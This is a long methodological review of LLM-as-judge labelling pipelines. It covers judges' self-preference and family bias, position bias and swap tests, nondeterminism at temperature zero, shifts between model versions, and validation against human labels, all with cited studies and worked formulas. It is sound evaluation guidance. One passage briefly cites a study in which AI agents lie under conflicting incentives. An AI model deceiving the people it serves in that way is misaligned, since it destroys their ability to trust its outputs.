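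### Measurements on newer models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by 0.25 or less. Each model then compared its own answers with others, once in each order. They measured the bias as the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

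Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, choosing its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 19.3% against 42.2%. Seven models failed a basic test of picking the better answer when the difference was large, so their scores are not very informative.

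Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of inconsistent verdicts. Yang and colleagues argue that it also removes general preferences for a style, but the baseline averages over pairs in which either answer could have the preferred style. A judge that prefers detailed answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the fixed-answer method on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, then each ranked all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges favoured themselves:

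| Judge | Places above the outside judges' ranking | Share of rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Neither column is enough by itself to judge a model's bias. Qwen3.8-27B rarely ranked its own answers above its rivals', but its answers were the weakest of the eight models', and it still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but the other judges placed its answers second on average, so it could have moved them up by about one place at most.

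Giving the judges five scoring criteria did not reduce the bias. On 100 questions ranked without any criteria, the bias was 1.26 places. Physicians have not yet checked the rankings, so some judges may be ranking their own answers higher because those answers are better.

These results are largely compatible because the studies count different things. Roytburg and colleagues count only the extra votes a judge gives its own wrong answers compared with another model's wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues count any difference between a judge and the other judges, including differences in taste. For example, a model that favours caution will write cautious answers and rank them highly, but it would also rank anyone else's cautious answers highly.

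### Recognition, familiar wording and shared beliefs

The oldest proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own output. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and wrote a short reason, and a judge then picked between its own answer and another model's. When the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges were more likely to choose answers they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made it harder for the judge to recognise and reduced how often the judge chose it. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer, so a loss of quality probably doesn't explain the result.

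The synonyms also made the wording less predictable for the judge, so this experiment can't separate recognition from familiarity. Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity directly, as the probability a judge's model assigns to each word of an answer. Words in answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable as words in other answers. Controlling for this probability reduced the coefficient for family preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since a family's training could make certain answers both more predictable and more highly rated. The models in this study date from 2024.

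Mahbub and Feng's next experiment is evidence that wording isn't the only cause. They had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This should have removed the advantage of familiar wording, but harmful self-preference increased. They attribute the increase to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles no longer differed.

To test whether judges follow style or belief, Mahbub and Feng then paired each option with a reason written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the reason for it was their own. The researchers attribute this to the judges recognising their own writing, but strong models may also write more convincing reasons, and the experiment did not control for this. The weaker judges tended to favour the rival's reasoning, even when it supported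 their own wrong option.

Shared training is another possible source of family preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models that can read images wrote captions, then scored their own and one another's. All 12 favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which reused parts of its training data or components. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, favoured each other too, so the developer is only a rough guide to which models will favour each other.

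### Being told who wrote the output

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing text. Ten models each chose 20 elements, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

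Without authorship labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other selections, but most other judges also rated them highly. Adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary between judges.

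Chae and colleagues then added a note saying that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher with the first note than with the second, and the real source made almost no difference. Most judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those of the others. The effect also appeared with research proposals, where the overall score rose by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, although the feasibility score fell.

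A verification prompt that opens with "Here is the label you gave earlier" contains the same kind of note. It could make a judge in a labelling pipeline more reluctant to revise the label, even if another model had produced it. No one has tested this on codebook labels, but leaving the phrase out has no downside.

### Why labels are different

A yes-or-no label has no writing style. If two models both wrongly label the Berlin Wall reply "yes", their labels are identical, so a judge that sees only the labels cannot favour its own. Its self-preference, as Roytburg and colleagues define it, would have to be zero unless the prompt identified the label's author.

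A judge may favour a label from its own model because it responds to the style of the rationale, or because it reads the text the same way as before and reaches the same conclusion. Removing the rationales eliminates only the first cause. The second is better described as a shared error, and it is likely to be common when one model both labels and judges. In Chen's test, errors were much more strongly correlated across repeated samples from one model than across different models.

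This is an inference from studies of other kinds of output. None of the experiments here has a model settle disagreements between its own codebook label and another classifier's. Mahbub and Feng's test is the closest, because each answer paired a chosen option with a reason, much like a label and a rationale. But it had four options instead of two, no codebook, and passages of about 4,200 words.

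### When the judge is also one of the classifiers

Take the earlier example of two classifiers with correlated errors, here called A and B, which are each 80% accurate and disagree on 19.2% of texts. Each is right on half of those. The judge uses the same model as classifier A. It keeps A's label with probability k when A is right and with probability h when A is wrong:

final accuracy = 80% + 9.6% × (1 − h) − 9.6% × (1 − k) = 80% + 9.6% × (k − h)

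The judge therefore helps only if it keeps A's right labels more often than A's wrong ones:

| Judge's behaviour | Keeps A's right labels (k) | Keeps A's wrong labels (h) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always sides with A** | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| **Strongly favours A** | 90% | 72% | 81.7% |
| **Mildly favours A** | 90% | 39% | 84.9% |
| **Favours neither** | 80% | 20% | 85.8% |

The values of 72% and 39% for h come from Mahbub and Feng's experiment. When their own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, Mistral Small, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 20B still chose their own 71% to 73% of the time, and GLM-4.5-Air did so 39% of the time. These rates exclude verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The values of k are assumptions, and the rates for codebook labels could be quite different.

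In the second row, the pipeline adds a second classifier and a judge but gains less than two points over classifier A alone. Self-preference may explain only part of this. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading task, Llama 4 Scout's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 35.3% to 6.5%, and the preference disappeared for two smaller models. These judges would usually have chosen a wrong answer from another model too. A model can also revise its own labels, as it did in the tutoring study where self-verification outperformed cross-verification.

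A bias towards A doesn't always reduce accuracy. If it raises k and h equally, their difference stays the same, and so does the final accuracy. With k at 90% and h at 30%, for instance, the pipeline still reaches 85.8%. Favouring A can even improve accuracy if A is the better classifier.

A judge's bias towards one classifier changes which errors remain. If classifier A says "yes" too often, a judge that favours A will let more of those wrong labels into the final count. A study comparing how often different chatbots give in could then reach the wrong conclusion, even though the pipeline's overall accuracy looks unchanged.

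### How well the remedies work

Most of the remedies have been tested only on written answers, and each study measured bias in its own way, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared directly:

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| **Hide the models' names** | Bias of 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown |
| **Replace two words in the judge's own answer** | Right answer chosen 3 to 7 points more often when the judge's own was wrong |
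| **Have the judge paraphrase its rival's answer** | Harmful self-preference increased |
| **Compare answers one criterion at a time** | Bias 31.5% lower on average in four models |
| **Reason before the verdict** | Reduced bias in some tests and increased it in others |
| **Combine five judges** | Self-preference score of 0.15, against 0.86 to 3.03 for single models |

In the medical study, the bias was about 8% smaller when names were shown than when they were hidden. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' result, but their notes told the judge directly which output was its own. The difference may arise because a judge that sees the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" does not connect it with itself, but neither study tested this. A pipeline should still leave authorship out of the judge's prompt, but no one should rely on that to prevent self-preference.

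Changing the wording of rationales takes little effort but has limited benefits. In Mahbub and Feng's study, the two-word change raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points. For labelling, a third model could rewrite both rationales in one neutral style, leaving any quotations untouched so that code can still check them. This would hide which model wrote each rationale but might also increase the influence of shared beliefs, as the judge's paraphrases did. Showing the judge no rationales removes the stylistic cues completely, along with any useful evidence the rationales contain.

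Comparing answers one criterion at a time reduced bias by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat but by less than 20% on average in the other three models, so the overall average depends heavily on LongCat-Flash-Chat. The method suits answers that must be judged on several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. A codebook label could instead be split into separate questions, such as whether the reply keeps its claim and whether it offers a new one.

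Results conflict on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Yang and colleagues also found slight increases in bias in some cases.

Using a judge from another family is the most direct remedy. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but cautions that the bias may persist because models share training data. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 points. If the preference were the same for labels, a judge from A's family would choose A's label in about 130 more of the 1,920 disagreements in 10,000 texts. Changing the judge would prevent that, but models from different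 families also share many errors, and a less capable judge could easily reduce accuracy more than the bias did.

In Koyama and colleagues' captioning study, combining judges gave the largest reduction in this bias. The five-model panel agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one dataset and slightly less well on another. However, its weights came from about 26,000 human ratings, and few labelling teams have that many. The panel also scored captions from one of its own members well below average. A simple vote among judges would need separate testing, particularly if several judges come from the same model family as one classifier.

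A team can estimate the bias in its own pipeline by giving the same disagreements to three judges: A's model, B's model and a model from another family. If A's model picks A's label in 65% of them and the outside judge does so in 50%, the 15-point gap includes both self-preference and ordinary differences in how the models read the texts. Running the test with and without rationales shows how much of the gap depends on them. If the team has reference labels for the same texts, it can also calculate k and h for each judge and find out whether the gap makes the final labels less accurate.

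## Judges that contradict themselves

A judge that seems to favour classifier A's labels may only be favouring whichever label comes first in its prompt. If the pipeline always lists A's label first, the two tendencies look identical. Running the judge again with the labels in the other order can separate them, but a judge may also change its verdict when the order stays the same. A team therefore has to work out which of five causes is behind a changed verdict:

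| What differs between two runs | How to test it separately | Whether a vote over repeated runs helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Random choice of words** | Repeat the same prompt at the pipeline's usual settings | Yes |
| **Rounding in the computation** | Repeat the same prompt at temperature zero | Yes |
| **Order of the proposed labels** | Swap the labels | No, unless the runs use both orders |
| **Wording of the prompt** | Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | No, unless the runs use several wordings |
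| **Version of the model** | Rerun saved texts on the new version | No |

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature controls how those scores become probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, with a score of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no". At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of 73%, so about one run in four returns "no". At 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 88%. At zero, the judge takes the token with the highest score, which here is "yes".

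This removes the random choice, but the scores can still differ slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from long sums, and if "yes" and "no" are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse the verdict.

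*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order of addition changes, drawing on work by He and others at the company Thinking Machines Lab. A provider's servers process requests from many users in the same batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is, and it affects how the software divides up the sums. The same batch can give the same result every time, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

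In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answer to one prompt at temperature zero changed from the 58th token onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. Larger batches gave the original answer. This example shows that such changes can happen, but not that they are common. A judge that writes a long justification before its verdict probably has more chances to diverge than one that returns only a label, because one changed word alters the context for everything after it.

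These small differences can affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. A small reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths had a standard deviation of up to 9% with 16-bit numbers, but barely varied with more precise 32-bit numbers.

Software can prevent batch size from affecting the sums, but it slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but processed about 61.5% fewer tokens per second. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for teams that run their own models.

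Teams that use a commercial service usually have no such option, and users can't change the temperature of some models. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, says the sampling settings were removed from Claude Opus 4.7. An error message posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. A team using such a model can still measure the variation by repeating its prompts.

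### How often the same judge changes its verdict

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, a judge reads two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B, all well below the usual target of 0.8. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

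Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1, then ten times each at zero. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a pair:

| Mean flip rate | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The variation was concentrated in a minority of pairs. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini's median flip rate was only 4%, but eight pairs had rates above 20%. On average, it took a vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 runs to match it 90% of the time. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers with similar scores, so verdicts should be more stable when one answer is clearly better.

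Yagubyan attributes the changes in verdict that remained at temperature zero to variation in the computation. The order of the answers could also have caused them, because the study randomised which answer came first. If a judge always chose the first answer, its verdicts would appear to change about half the time, and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one pair at temperature zero.

These comparisons are a poor guide to how often a judge will change a codebook label, because a judge comparing two good answers may have no clear reason to choose either, while a codebook provides a rule and a fixed set of labels. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested a task much closer to labelling. They combined 12 models with three prompts and had them give yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items, judging, for example, whether a chatbot's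 answer encouraged harm. The least stable combination of model and prompt still had 95.54% agreement over five runs at temperature zero.

Fixed labels can be less stable than that. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their three judges label whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Alpha was 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788, higher than on MT-Bench for every judge but below 0.8. These judges sampled with some randomness, which probably explains part of the difference from Biskupski and Kleber's results. Alpha and raw agreement also aren't directly comparable.

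Haldar and Hockenmaier measured accuracy on the same summaries with one run, with a vote over three runs, and with sampling turned off. They averaged the accuracy for consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| | One run | Vote over three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 version** | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

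Removing the randomness by turning off sampling didn't seem to make the judges more accurate. The paper concludes that it made them less accurate, but the losses are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Voting helped all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

### Position bias and the swap test

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The swap test checks for it by running the same comparison twice, with the options in opposite orders. If the judge chooses the same option both times, the order didn't determine the verdict, but if it chooses the same position both times, its verdict followed the order.

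In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks at temperature zero, with the models' built-in reasoning turned off. They defined position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first position. They also measured test-retest reliability, which is 1 if a judge gives the same verdicts on every run.

On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability in the study, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A team that only repeated its prompts would have rated both among the most dependable judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was 0.002, so models from the same family can differ greatly.

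A low position bias doesn't guarantee that verdicts are unaffected by order. Let f be the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the first option in both orders, and s the share on which it chooses the second in both. If there are no ties:

share of verdicts that change option after a swap = f + s

position bias = |f − s| / 2

If f and s are both 15%, the bias is zero even though 30% of the verdicts depend on the order. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 means that at least 38% of its verdicts depended on the order. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that highly repeatable judges have a bias below 0.10, but a judge could pass that check even if its verdicts followed the order on a fifth of pairs. A team should therefore count the changed verdicts directly.

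Harder comparisons usually produce more of these changes. In Norman and colleagues' study, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder test.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found the same pattern when they had models judge every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of different quality, and on 25% when one model had written all six. On a smaller sample, human verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% and 33.2% of pairs respectively, but different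 people judged the two orders, so some of that inconsistency is ordinary disagreement. The models ran at their default temperatures, so their figures include random variation as well as order effects.

Feng and colleagues also had a judge write its criteria once for each question, then apply them to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. A codebook similarly fixes the criteria, which is another reason to expect codebook labels to be more stable than comparisons.

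### Swapping the classifiers' labels

A judge that settles disagreements between classifiers has two options in front of it, so it can have position bias even though its final answer is a codebook label. With the Berlin Wall reply, classifier A proposed "no" and classifier B proposed "yes". For the swap test, one prompt lists A's label first and the other lists B's label first. Each rationale moves with its label, and everything else stays the same. The pipeline then records which label the judge chose, not whether it was first or second:

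| Verdict when "no" is first | Verdict when "yes" is first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **No** | **No** | The judge supports "no" in both orders |
| **Yes** | **Yes** | The judge supports "yes" in both orders |
| **No** | **Yes** | The verdict follows the first position |
| **Yes** | **No** | The verdict follows the second position |

If the judge's verdict changes when the order changes, it doesn't show which label is right. With a yes-or-no label, the judge will be right in one order and wrong in the other. If this happens on 480 of the 1,920 disagreements in the earlier example (a quarter), about 240 of those texts will get the wrong label.

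Randomising the order stops the judge from systematically favouring the classifier whose label always comes first, but it doesn't correct those labels. It is better to run both orders and treat a split verdict as unresolved. The pipeline can then have the judge label the text from the codebook without seeing either proposal, or send the text to a person. If there are too many split verdicts for people to review, the team can use the label from whichever classifier did better on the reference labels.

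If a judge reviews a single proposed label, the team can't swap the order of candidates, but it can still vary the order of the permitted labels, as it can for a classifier.

### New wording and new model versions

Yagubyan tested two judges on ten pairs of answers, using two prompts with the same meaning. A judge's most common verdict changed between prompts in five of the 20 cases. The second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference. Twenty cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the changes are a good reason to test a reworded prompt before using it.

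A new model version can change the results even if the prompt stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this in a pre-registered study, which fixed its hypotheses and methods before data collection. Twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, with at least three runs per essay.

The study focused on severity, which is how harshly a judge scores on average. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet all the judges correlated similarly with the human scores, at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge puts the essays in roughly the right order, so it can't detect that all the scores are too low.

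All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Version change | Old version, relative to people | New version, relative to people | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5** | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6** | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6** | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| **Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite** | −148 | −23 | +125 |
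| **Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick** | +30 | −40 | −71 |

(Some changes differ from the other columns by a point because of rounding.)

Only two of the five changes brought the scores closer to the human ones, so a newer version isn't necessarily a better match. The changes may also include differences in the software that ran the models. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so keeping an old version isn't always possible.

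In a labelling pipeline, a change in the judge's severity would change how often it outputs "yes". Suppose a team labels January's chatbot replies with one version of the judge and June's with a stricter one. The chatbots could seem to give in less often in June even if their behaviour hadn't changed. The team can avoid this by relabelling all the replies with the same version.

### Stable judges that are wrong

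Most of Sunkavalli's judges were very consistent, and nine of the 12 reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run. But none of this consistency corrected their severity. If a judge's average error is its bias, and its scores vary randomly around that average, the expected squared error from these two sources after k runs is:

error² = bias² + variance of one run / k

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of −189 points relative to the human reference. The variance between runs, averaged over all the judges, was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. If Sonnet's variance equals that average, its typical error is 194 points after one run, 190 after nine and 189 after 100. Averaging more runs makes the score much more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

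Voting on labels has the same limit as repeated sampling from a single classifier. If a judge always chooses the first proposal, repeated runs in the same order will produce a unanimous vote for it. More runs would only make the team more confident in the result.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small, older judges on 300 answers from a very weak language model. Each judge scored every answer out of 100 three times. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average score from nine people and were 23 points too high on average. The people agreed closely with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.967. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its scores less often, on 92.3% of the answers, but correlated more strongly with the human average, at 0.340.

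Having a stable judge review its own verdict doesn't reliably help. When Biskupski and Kleber tried this with six models, the F1 score fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

### A repeat-and-swap test on 200 texts

A team can separate random variation from order effects with 800 calls to the judge:

1. Choose 200 texts at random from those on which the two classifiers disagree. (In the earlier example, a random 200 from the whole dataset would include only about 38 disagreements.)
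2. Run the judge four times on each text, twice with A's label first and twice with B's. Use the pipeline's normal settings, and turn off any caching that would return a saved answer.
3. Calculate the repeat rate, which is how often two runs in the same order give different labels. There are two such comparisons per text.
4. Calculate the swap rate, which is how often two runs in opposite orders give different labels. There are four such comparisons per text.

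The difference between the two rates measures the effect of order. For one text, let p be the chance that the judge chooses A's label when it comes first, and q the chance when it comes second:

repeat rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

swap rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

swap rate − repeat rate = (p − q)²

If order has no effect, p equals q and the two rates are the same apart from chance. If the judge always chooses the first label, p is 1 and q is 0, so the repeat rate is zero and the swap rate is 100%. The following rates are invented, but they cover the main outcomes:

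| Repeat rate | Swap rate | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | **2%** | The verdicts are stable but may still be wrong | Use one run per text and check the labels against human ones |
| **15%** | **15%** | The verdicts vary at random | Take a vote over several runs and send close votes to a person |
| **2%** | **20%** | The verdicts follow the order on nearly a fifth of the texts | Run both orders and treat split verdicts as unresolved |
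| **15%** | **30%** | The verdicts vary at random and also depend on order | Try a clearer codebook or another judge, then repeat the test |

With only 200 texts, small differences between the rates could easily be due to chance. If the judge's answer changes on 20 of them, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 7% to 15%. The rates also apply only to disputed texts. If the judge reviews labels on which the classifiers agreed, the team should repeat the prompts on a separate sample of those.

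The team can test a new prompt or model version by rerunning the same 200 texts and comparing the new labels with the saved ones. If labels change more often than the repeat rate, the new prompt or version is probably responsible. The judge has become stricter or more lenient if 18 labels change in one direction and two in the other, whereas ten changes from "yes" to "no" and ten from "no" to "yes" leave the total for each label the same.

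In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100 essays. A yes-or-no label contains less information than a score out of 1,000, so a labelling team will generally need more texts to detect a similar change. Those texts should include some the classifiers agreed on, because a stricter judge may start rejecting those labels too.

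## Checking the pipeline against human labels and correcting its results

A team needs reference labels to check whether a judge's labels are right, because rerunning the judge and swapping the order of its options only tests whether the labels are stable. The team can also use the reference labels to correct its overall result, such as the estimated share of 10,000 chatbot replies that give in to a user's objection.

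### Drawing and labelling a sample

Before anyone writes a prompt, the team should draw a random sample of texts from the whole collection for people to label, and split the sample into two sets. With 500 texts, it might use 200 for development, which includes revising the codebook, choosing examples for the prompts and comparing models. It keeps the other 300 for the final test and doesn't look at the pipeline's results on them until the prompts, models and settings are final.

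Without this separation, a prompt can get the best score by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 300 texts, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would average about 93%. Prompts for the same model usually share errors, so the overestimate would be smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on fresh texts avoids it.

At least two people should label each text independently, using the same codebook as the models and without seeing any model's output. AI can still help them once they have recorded their own judgment. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked whether an AI agent's messages leaked private information or left out something relevant. They each submitted labels and an explanation, then saw an AI-generated comparison of the messages and could revise their answers. A team that copies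 this design should save the original answers as well as the revised ones, so that it can score the pipeline against labels the AI could not have influenced.

The main advantage of checking a random sample rather than only disagreements is that it includes texts on which the classifiers agreed. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.4, two classifiers agree on 8,080 of 10,000 texts, and about 1,040 of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 300 would include about 31 of these shared errors, while a sample of disagreements would include none, whatever its size. Disagreements are still useful for improving the codebook, but they can't show how accurate the whole set of labels is.

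The team can use the same 300 texts to score each classifier, the classifiers' majority vote, the judge working without proposed labels, and the final output. Similarly, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes one human check of a benchmark's test cases against their sources and another of the judge that labelled the agents' lies.

Small differences between stages can easily be due to chance. Suppose the judge changes 30 of the 300 labels, correcting 20 and making 10 wrong, which raises accuracy by 3.3 points. If each change were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10% of the time. Recall on a rare label is also uncertain, because few examples have that label. If 43 of the 300 replies truly give in and the pipeline finds 80% of them, the margin of error for that recall is about 12 points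 either way.

### The alternative annotator test

An accuracy score doesn't settle whether a model is good enough to replace a person, because people also make mistakes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the model with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 texts that they have all labelled:

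1. Leave out one person. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining people who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the left-out person's label.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as large as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as large as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all the texts, which gives one score for the model and one for the person.
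4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's score is higher than the person's score minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of people the model beat. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose two of three people label the Berlin Wall reply "no", the third labels it "yes", and the model labels it "no". When the test leaves out the person who chose "yes", the model agrees with both remaining people and the left-out person agrees with neither, so only the model gets a point. When it leaves out one of the others, that person and the model each agree with one of the remaining two, so both get a point.

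The second statistic is the average advantage probability, ρ, the model's score averaged over all the annotators. It estimates the chance that the model's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen annotator. Calderon and colleagues recommend it for comparing models because ω can take only a few values, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with three annotators.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some kind of prompt. GPT-4o beat nine of the ten online workers at labelling sentiment in restaurant reviews, but it beat none of the three experts at choosing the better of two chatbot conversations.

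The result depends heavily on ε. The paper suggests 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for online workers. At 0.2, a model with a score of 0.80 can beat a person with a score of 0.90. When ε was varied for four models, all four failed on nearly every dataset below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one above 0.3. A pass therefore usually means that the model is not much worse than a person, and a team should choose ε before it sees the results.

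The basic test can also be too easy when one label is rare. Suppose 45 of 300 replies give in, and three experts agree on every reply. A classifier that always answers "no" scores 0.85, while each expert scores 1.00. That gap of 0.15 is within an allowance of 0.2, and 300 texts are enough for the classifier to beat all three experts and pass. Calderon and colleagues describe a weighted version for unbalanced labels, and a team counting rare behaviour should use it.

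Passing the test justifies using the model instead of hiring another annotator like those in the test, for the label and kind of text tested. It doesn't show that the final count will be right. The test needs only labels, so a team can apply it to the final output of a whole pipeline. Calderon and colleagues tested single models and majority votes, but not a judge that reviews proposed labels.

### When people disagree about the label

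*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also compares models with individual people, but it doesn't treat any set of labels as the truth. Its three authors and 13 models labelled random samples of 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They all used the same codebooks, and the authors didn't discuss difficult cases. The table gives average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model:

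| | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven studies with higher human agreement** | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| **Seven studies with lower human agreement** | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The study concludes that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" at this task, which is a strong claim given how low the human benchmark is. The authors had no training in these labelling tasks, and GPT-5.5 helped to write the codebooks from the published articles. The study acknowledges that a trained team would probably agree more. A model could also match people as often as they match one another and still make different errors, such as answering "yes" too often.

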